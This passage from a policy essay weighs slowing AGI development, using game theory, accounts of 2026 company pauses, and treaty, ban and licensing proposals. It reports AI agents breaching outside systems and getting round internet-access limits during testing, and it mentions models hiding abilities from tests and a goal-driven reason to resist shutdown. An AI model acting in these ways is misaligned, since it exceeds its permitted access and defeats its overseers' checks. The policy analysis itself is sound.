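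LeCun's first claim, about the route to AGI, supports the sceptic more than it supports the case for slowing, but it doesn't show that AGI would be safe. If that claim is right, much current capabilities research isn't bringing AGI nearer, and much current safety research is about the wrong machines. His second claim is about the danger itself. The usual reply is Bostrom and Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off. LeCun's answer depends on engineers being able to specify the right limits, which is a large part of what safety researchers are trying to learn.

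The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case that doesn't depend on language models failing. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, whose effects arrive over decades because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, access limits and liability. They think governments should make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse, and that drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence could do harm by concentrating power in a few companies. Their argument is strong if adoption stays slow, but it is less reassuring about a system that does damage inside the company that built it, before anyone has adopted it.

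Some people who take the danger seriously distrust the theoretical arguments for it. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote this year that people who don't build AI systems daily overrate neat arguments about how those systems will behave. Häggström replied that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes disaster less likely, he should explain it.

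How low an estimate of the risk has to be to defeat the premise depends on which remedy it is meant to justify. Suppose the chance that AGI kills everyone is 0.1%, which is an expected loss of eight million of the people now alive. Suppose also that a successful AGI would immediately halve the death rate. A one-year delay would then cost about 31 million lives, so it would be a bad bargain for people now alive even if it removed the risk entirely. At a risk of 1%, the delay would have to remove about two-fifths of the danger to break even. (Counting lives this way ignores that most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. Counting future generations favours delay far more.)

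Safety research is much easier to justify than a slowdown. If a life is worth $1 million, a tenth of the American figure behind Jones's estimate, then $1 billion of research pays for itself if it reduces the chance of extinction by one in eight million. At a total risk of 0.1%, it would have to remove only 1/8,000 of that risk. A moderate sceptic can therefore reject a slowdown and still support a large increase in safety research. Someone who rejects both has to believe either that the risk is practically zero or that the research would accomplish almost nothing.

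## Why restraint by one company or country is not enough

Even if slowing AGI down is worthwhile, a company that slows down alone may delay it very little. Say three companies are 36, 37 and 40 months away from AGI. If the leader pauses for six months, the second company gets there after 37 months, so AGI arrives only one month later than it would have. If the first two pause for six months, it arrives four months later. AGI is delayed by the full six months only if all three pause.

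One company can therefore delay AGI by no more than its lead over the next company, unless that company depends on copying the leader, in which case a pause slows both. The delay can also do harm. Suppose the leader is a month ahead, and its AGI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for the second company's. If the leader pauses and the second company gets there first, AGI arrives a month later but with triple the risk. A careful developer can use this as a reason to stay in front, but every developer can call itself careful, and if they all reason this way, none of them will slow down.

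The sixth premise is therefore that restraint works only if developers and governments coordinate it. How strong the coordination must be depends on what each would do if it trusted the others to hold back.

### Two games

In Grace's game, two players have ten units of wealth each and can pay one unit to build AI. If the chance of disaster is 20% and only one player builds, that player has an 80% chance of ending up with both players' wealth and a 20% chance of ending up with nothing. The builder's expected wealth is therefore 16 units, or 15 after paying for the AI. If both build and avoid disaster, each keeps ten units on average. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's expected wealth and the second is B's.

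| 20% chance of disaster | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **A builds** | 15, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 15 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 7 by building and nothing by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B, so both build and get 7 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. A promise from B to hold back doesn't help, because A gets its highest payoff by building while B keeps the promise.

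A 50% chance of disaster changes the game.

| 50% chance of disaster | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

Now each player does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Neither player wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so the agreement can hold without punishment if each is assured that the other is complying.

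In the second table, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will. If the chance of disaster is 60%, being more than 50% sure is enough, because winning alone is worth less. More players make it harder to be sure enough. In a race between six companies, the agreement may fail if any one of them builds. A company that is 95% sure that each of its five rivals will hold back is then only 77% sure that all of them will, if they decide independently. If the chance of disaster is 50%, that company should build, although it would prefer that nobody did.

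Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement. In the first table, a fine of six units for building would cut the payoff for building alone from 15 to 9, and each player's payoff when both build from 7 to 1, which would turn the game into a stag hunt. A fine of more than seven would make holding back the better choice whatever the other player did. If inspectors caught only half of the builders, the fines would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

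### Which game AGI resembles

The two tables differ only in the chance of disaster, so people who disagree about the risk from AGI will also disagree about which game is being played. In Grace's version, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 45%, which is far above most researchers' estimates. But she counts a disaster as a loss of ten units, the same as losing the race. If a player thinks extinction is ten times worse than that, the switch comes at about 8%. At a 10% risk, two players who think this way are in a stag hunt, while two who care only about wealth are in a prisoner's dilemma.

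There may also be no dilemma if AI creates new wealth. In Grace's game, the players compete for wealth that already exists. If AI instead doubled everyone's wealth at a 5% risk of disaster, each player would expect 18 units if both built it and only 10 if both held back. Neither would want joint restraint, even if they trusted each other more.

Gao Wen, who directs China's Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not hold it back, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. He would restrict only systems that might go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals. That is a large exception, because those are the systems safety researchers worry about most.

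American officials talk more as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping their lead is worthwhile whatever China does. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, calls a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

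Many people inside the AI companies say they would slow down if others did, but this is weak evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same thing, because it also wants the other side to hold back. What companies have given up when nobody had promised to follow is better evidence.

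### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A developer with a one-month lead can gain only a month by pausing, which supports the new condition. But only one company can have a significant lead at a time, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one would pause, and in a close race none would.

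People worried about AI safety founded Anthropic, and the company still decided not to bind itself to pause while its competitors carried on. This is probably the year's best evidence that restraint by one company is not enough.

In July, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for tools to set the speed of AI development deliberately, not for a halt. Such tools matter in a stag hunt, a situation where cooperating is best for everyone but only if the others cooperate too. Players who want to slow down together can't do so until they can agree on a speed and check that the others keep to it.

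Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment and agreed about pacing, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

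It makes sense for companies to admit evaluators before they agree to slow down. An evaluator inside each company can give its rivals some assurance, and a company loses little by admitting one even if no other company does. Slowing down would put it at a disadvantage unless its rivals slowed down too. An agreement to slow down may also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so the companies would probably need a government's permission.

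They would also need Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He cited Meta's delay of a model as an example of what a company can do by itself. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more alarmed in an essay of 22 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Wang as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy, a proposal that concerns the kind of technology more than the pace of development.

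OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their training without waiting for an agreement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. After Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

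In September, OpenAI announced a larger pause after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. It said it would pause other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Soon afterwards, it shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

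These pauses disprove the strictest form of the premise, since the companies stopped without a law or treaty and apparently without any promise from their rivals. They are also evidence against the view that competition makes every delay impossible, because giving up a flagship release must have cost OpenAI money.

But both companies had good private reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so it gains from fixing the fault whatever its rivals do. If a company waits for safety research to catch up, however, it bears most of the burden while everyone shares the benefit. The pauses show that a company will stop alone to regain control of its own systems, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop alone for a year to let researchers work out how to make AGI safe.

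Not every company slowed down. Google presented a new frontier model on 30 September, five days after OpenAI reported its second pause (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). OpenAI also kept control over when to resume, saying it would do so once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may become confident sooner than an outsider would.

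### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

When a leading company asks for a slowdown, critics suspect it of wanting to stay in the lead. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. The charge has some merit, because a company with popular models and a large income can afford auditors, lawyers and resident evaluators, while a new competitor may not be able to. A joint slowdown would also work as cartels do in other industries, sparing the leaders some of the enormous cost of racing each other while they kept charging customers for existing models.

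Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on the rule. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and governments forbid anyone to exceed the leader's present level for a year. The followers reach that level after six months, and the leader loses its advantage. If governments instead order every company to stop where it is, the leader keeps its six-month lead. A licence costing $50 million a year would also favour large companies, because they could easily pay it and small laboratories could not. When a company is accused of supporting a slowdown out of self-interest, it therefore makes more sense to examine the rule it supports than to reject every slowdown.

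The charge also fits some of the evidence poorly. Employees who ask for tools to slow the industry put their own pay and shares at some risk. OpenAI earned nothing from the model it shelved, while its competitors kept selling theirs. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and a company that is behind may want the freedom to catch up. Even if a company would benefit from its own proposal, it may still be right about the danger.

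Governments can accuse one another of the same thing. If the United States proposed a slowdown to China, the proposal would come from the country that is ahead and has spent years restricting which chips China can buy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an agreement on AI with six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to use robust internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, create teams to do this, work with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and praised self-regulation.

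The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
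- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place.
- By the same day, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop a more capable model. They could still help in a stag hunt, because a company that believes its rivals are taking precautions has less reason to drop its own. But the auditors' findings would have to reach the rivals or the public, and each company hires its own auditor. In a prisoner's dilemma the accord does very little, since a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty, although publishing the dates makes a missed deadline easier to notice.

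The administration's own priority is to stay ahead. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult groups ranging from consumers and religious organisations to AI companies. Its job, according to iDNES.cz, is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States continues to lead the world in superintelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. The White House said that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).)

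Trump has refused to slow AI down. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes his speech on 19 November to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence). He called it "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. According to sia.ru, when the heads of American AI companies called for slower development, he answered that the United States must not lose its lead to China.

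That answer uses the sixth premise as an argument against restraint. But Trump leads one of the two countries whose agreement matters most, so whether there is an agreement depends partly on him.

A federal law could bind all six signatories at once, because all are American, and none would have to trust the others. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, responded to Wang's essay by calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that it could not wait until 2027. Such a law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue.

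### The United States and China

Altman and Amodei took their warnings about AI to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*. The council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, so a binding limit from the council would need both countries to consent. Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that the United States will not consent soon.

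The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November, while Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the White House as saying it would take place by November.

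It is unclear whether that round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but there seems to be no public report that the officials met. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The agenda is more about precautions than speed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before releasing a system. This looks more promising than a debate about slowing down. If both governments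 required the same tests, neither country's companies would lose ground by running them.

The incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But joint restraint would require each side to know how quickly the other is approaching AGI, and the channel doesn't provide that information.

Bessent reported from Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this had nothing to do with competition, because both sides agree that no major operation should start without a human involved. According to VOA, the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure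 could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the limits are clear. This resembles a stag hunt, because a commander who suspects that the enemy has handed its decisions to machines has a reason to do the same, and an unwritten promise does little to ease that suspicion.

Meanwhile, competition over chips got worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were warm in public but left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The restrictions may lengthen the American lead and so give American companies more room to be careful. They may also convince Chinese officials that any American talk of caution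 is an attempt to keep China behind. That would increase enmity, which never makes anyone safer in the race models.

Xi speaks more warmly about cooperation than Trump does, but he means sharing AI rather than restraining its development. In July he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he urged governments to use open-source AI and help poorer countries develop their own. Sharing the technology would reduce the inequality he warned about. It would also spread capable models more widely, and every additional developer makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

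A country, like a company, can slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. If Chinese AI were that far behind, Congress could slow American companies for a year without waiting for Beijing, and they would still be ahead. Chinese models are probably much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are, since Chinese developers can buy some American chips under licence and make better use of the ones they have. Still, a government that believes its rival is years behind can't easily argue that it would lose the lead by pausing for a few months.

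## Proposals for coordinating or limiting AGI development

Any joint limit on AGI development must specify what developers may not do, who can change the rules and when the limit ends. The main proposals are a ban, a pause that begins when agreed warning signs appear, licences backed by an international agency, a single joint project, and mutual threats of sabotage without a treaty. Part of the disagreement among their supporters is about what is most likely to go wrong.

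### The call for a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes its October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

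More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a call for a ban on AI superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as a signatory.

The statement doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proved safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. If people meant what they told the pollster, public support would probably follow once scientists agreed, so the scientific condition would decide how long the ban lasted. Requiring broad consensus also gives the most cautious scientists something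 close to a veto.

Lawmakers in two countries have since drafted bans. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill written by ControlAI, a campaign group. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round human authorities. It would also let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that might contribute to building such a system. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Without the government's support, the bill had little chance of getting past its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, according to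 Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also create a federal AI agency (The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026)). Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* says the bill would halt all other advanced AI research until new safety rules were in place. Both bills would require their governments to seek a global treaty, since a national law can't stop anyone from building superintelligence abroad.

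### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out what such a treaty might contain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The statement on superintelligence would still allow companies to build an AGI no smarter than a person. Scher and colleagues want development to stop earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

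The treaty would limit training by the amount of computing used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only approved methods, and only with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safety testing, medicine and self-driving vehicles |
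| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Developers already train models with more computing than these limits allow. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about four times that amount. People could keep using such models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

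The rules on chips exist to enforce the rules on training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group could do minor experiments but would struggle to break the main limit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely to run existing models. Factories would keep making AI chips under supervision, and the treaty's governing council could cap yearly production so that chips didn't pile up and allow a sudden jump if a country left.

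### Limits on research

A cap on computing slows AI only if researchers don't find ways to train more capable models with the same computing. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Somebody with 16 chips could then train it in a week without telling anyone. At the newer estimate of a tenfold cut each year, the same drop would take two years.

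Inspectors could lower the limits every year to keep up, but a limit on unmonitored chips that fell by two-thirds a year would drop below a single H100 after two and a half years. Inspectors would soon have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They therefore conclude that a ban on large training runs can't last unless it also covers some research.

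Their treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs
- ways of spreading training across many small sites, or of staying under the limits on computing
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would label each restricted project either "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Governments would have to stop prohibited work and punish anyone who did it. They also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or help such a project in another country. Anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, finding drugs or modelling the climate, would stay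 legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

General encouragement, such as a tax credit for AI companies, adds researchers of every kind, whereas the treaty would remove researchers from capabilities work in particular. In the hypothetical field of 60 safety researchers and 940 capabilities researchers, AGI was 20 years away and safety was 30. A ban that stopped nine-tenths of the capabilities work would put AGI 200 years away. Even if the confusion also halved the amount of safety research, safety would take 60 years and still come first. This calculation assumes steady progress, but one lucky discovery by the remaining tenth could greatly shorten the 200 years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold in one step.

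The transformer also shows how hard it would be to decide what to restrict. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 to improve machine translation, so an official applying an exemption for work on particular applications might well have approved it. ICLR and ICML accepted nearly 11,000 papers on subjects other than safety in 2026, and many of them describe training improvements that could help with medical scans or with AGI. The office could watch for methods that spread from one application to another, but by then people would already have read about them.

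Safety research would face the same difficulty. The draft treaty allows exceptions for safety testing but has no general exemption for safety research. RLHF began as a safety project and made chatbots much more useful, so an office applying these rules might have classed it as controlled or banned research. The limit on further training would also hamper experiments on large models. If Pei Wang was right that people can learn to make AGI safe only by building more advanced systems, the ban would stop the work that might allow governments to lift it. If safety researchers still have years of work to do on existing models, as the backlog in interpretability suggests, this problem would matter much less at first.

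The rules would directly affect fairly few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred are essential to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Most of them presumably want to keep their jobs and obey the law, so governments could prevent much of the forbidden research just by ending grants for it and stopping its publication. A few determined people with ordinary computers and an unfamiliar approach to AI would be much harder to stop.

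Banning publication raises a legal problem in the United States. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. When *The Progressive* planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works, the government went to court to stop it, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this secrecy violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing training methods would reopen that question for a much larger field, which has always published openly.

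### Who would control the ban

The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which other countries might join later. The council would act only by unanimous agreement. A technical body under a director-general would handle daily decisions and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but any council member could veto its decisions. The two countries' control reflects their share of the world's AI computing capacity, which The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts at about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Other countries would be accepting rules that two rivals wrote. A surprise inspection would also need the council's unanimous approval, so either rival could block an inspection of itself.

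The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for years and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and perhaps a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think this could take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members could still attack its AI facilities if it tried to build superintelligence.

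The strongest argument for a ban is that it doesn't require anyone to know which training run will be dangerous, or to trust a company to stop in time. A ban would also make restraint last longer than one country could manage. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. Only a ban that also covered the rest of the world could give safety research decades.

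The main objection is that governments would gain dangerous powers over research and computing. They could use a register of researchers, for example, to find and silence critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose to limit abuse by keeping the new powers narrow and open to scrutiny by several countries. The strength of their reply depends on how near superintelligence is. If it is a few years away, a handful of people may soon hold more power than any ministry of research. If it is 50 years away or impossible, governments would be using surveillance to prevent a danger that is distant or doesn't exist.

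Other critics might call the treaty too permissive. It lets countries keep their chips, so a country that decided to openly break it could quickly start a large training run. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips because running existing models brings large benefits and they expect inspectors to be able to monitor chip use.

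They admit that no government is ready to sign, and describe stages that might lead governments to do so. The United States and China could first promise not to begin AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and banks. Next they would set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential lists of their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. Limits would come only after inspectors had practised. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September fits the early part of this plan, although neither leader has described it as a step towards a ban.

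### A pause triggered by warning signs

A government that doubts the danger may still agree to stop if the danger becomes obvious. Under a conditional pause, developers continue until a system shows an ability that everyone has agreed in advance is too dangerous. That ability might be guiding an amateur through making a pandemic virus, escaping from its developer's computers, or doing most AI research without help.

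*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a pause scheme for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops the relevant work, and the other developers stop similar work once they hear of the failure. They study the problem, add precautions and resume only when they meet agreed safety standards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a law. Whoever runs the tests has most of the power, because the results determine when a pause begins and ends.

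Governments could agree to pause if AI shows an agreed sign of danger, without first agreeing on how likely that is. Suppose one government thinks there is a 1% chance of seeing the sign within five years, and another thinks there is a 60% chance. The first can sign because it expects never to have to pause, and the second because it expects the pause to protect it. However, the first may also be careless about preparing for a pause it doesn't expect. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. An agreement could include both his condition that others take part and the condition that there is evidence of danger.

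*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues against waiting for another warning. Scher and colleagues explain that waiting could be a mistake because nobody can reliably tell when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, stopping new training isn't enough, because somebody also has to control every copy in use. Meanwhile, more chips spread around the world, and governments may build secret data centres.

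Supporters can answer that the trigger should be set well below the dangerous level. Suppose an ability doubles every four months, developers test for it every six months, and governments need three months after a failed test to impose the pause. In the worst case, nine months pass between reaching the trigger and stopping, and the ability grows almost fivefold, so the trigger would have to be no more than a fifth of the dangerous level. This works for abilities that grow steadily and that tests can measure, but it gives little protection against a sudden jump or a model that recognises the test and hides what it can do.

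The events of 2026 are discouraging for this design. Many people would have named something like the July break-in at Hugging Face in advance as a warning sign, yet no joint pause followed. The break-in might have had more effect if governments had already agreed how to respond. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Agreeing on one would be a modest first step, and would make it harder for a company to reinterpret its threshold after an accident.

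### Licences and international inspection

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, restrict their use and demand audits. Developers could keep building more capable models if they met the authority's standards.

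The comparison with the IAEA can mislead, because national regulators license nuclear reactors, while the IAEA checks that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency that followed this model would leave licensing to national regulators and check that each country enforced common rules. In 2023, Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed a similar agency that would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, so a company that moved to an uncertified country to escape the rules would lose many of its customers.

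A licensing agency would decide what counts as adequate safety, though governments would appoint its leaders and fund it. Each developer could proceed as soon as its system passed, so the limits would have no common end date. The best argument for licensing is that safe systems would reach the public without waiting decades for a worldwide agreement that all AI is safe, while a company that skipped precautions to overtake a rival would not get a licence.

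Licensing assumes that inspectors can recognise a safe system. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align a very advanced AI with human values. A supporter can reply that inspectors who don't know whether a system is safe should refuse the licence. Licensing would then act as a ban on the most dangerous systems, and the ban would loosen automatically as the science improved.

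An official who refuses a licence for an AGI system would be delaying a product worth billions of dollars because of a danger they can't demonstrate, while the developer's government and customers press for approval. A small error rate would also matter. If inspectors wrongly approved one dangerous system in 20, and 20 such systems came before them, the chance of at least one mistake would be 64%, assuming independent errors. The licensing agency would need a rule that developers must prove their systems are safe, and enough independence to keep to it.

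The Korea Times proposes slowing AGI development first, then gradually building up to an agency. Governments would use the time to build ways to detect secret development, assess dangerous abilities independently and share news of incidents. Voluntary agreements between laboratories would then lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body. This order makes sense because an agency without those tools could do little more than collect companies' promises. But the slowdown has to begin before the agency exists to enforce it, so at first it would depend on the same voluntary restraint that has proved unreliable.

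### A single joint project

Governments could also merge competing AGI projects into one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The consortium would put safety first, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build narrow AI. Miotti now campaigns for a ban as the founder of ControlAI. The two ideas complement each other, since MAGIC would require a ban on everyone else, and governments might one day end a ban by letting a joint project go ahead.

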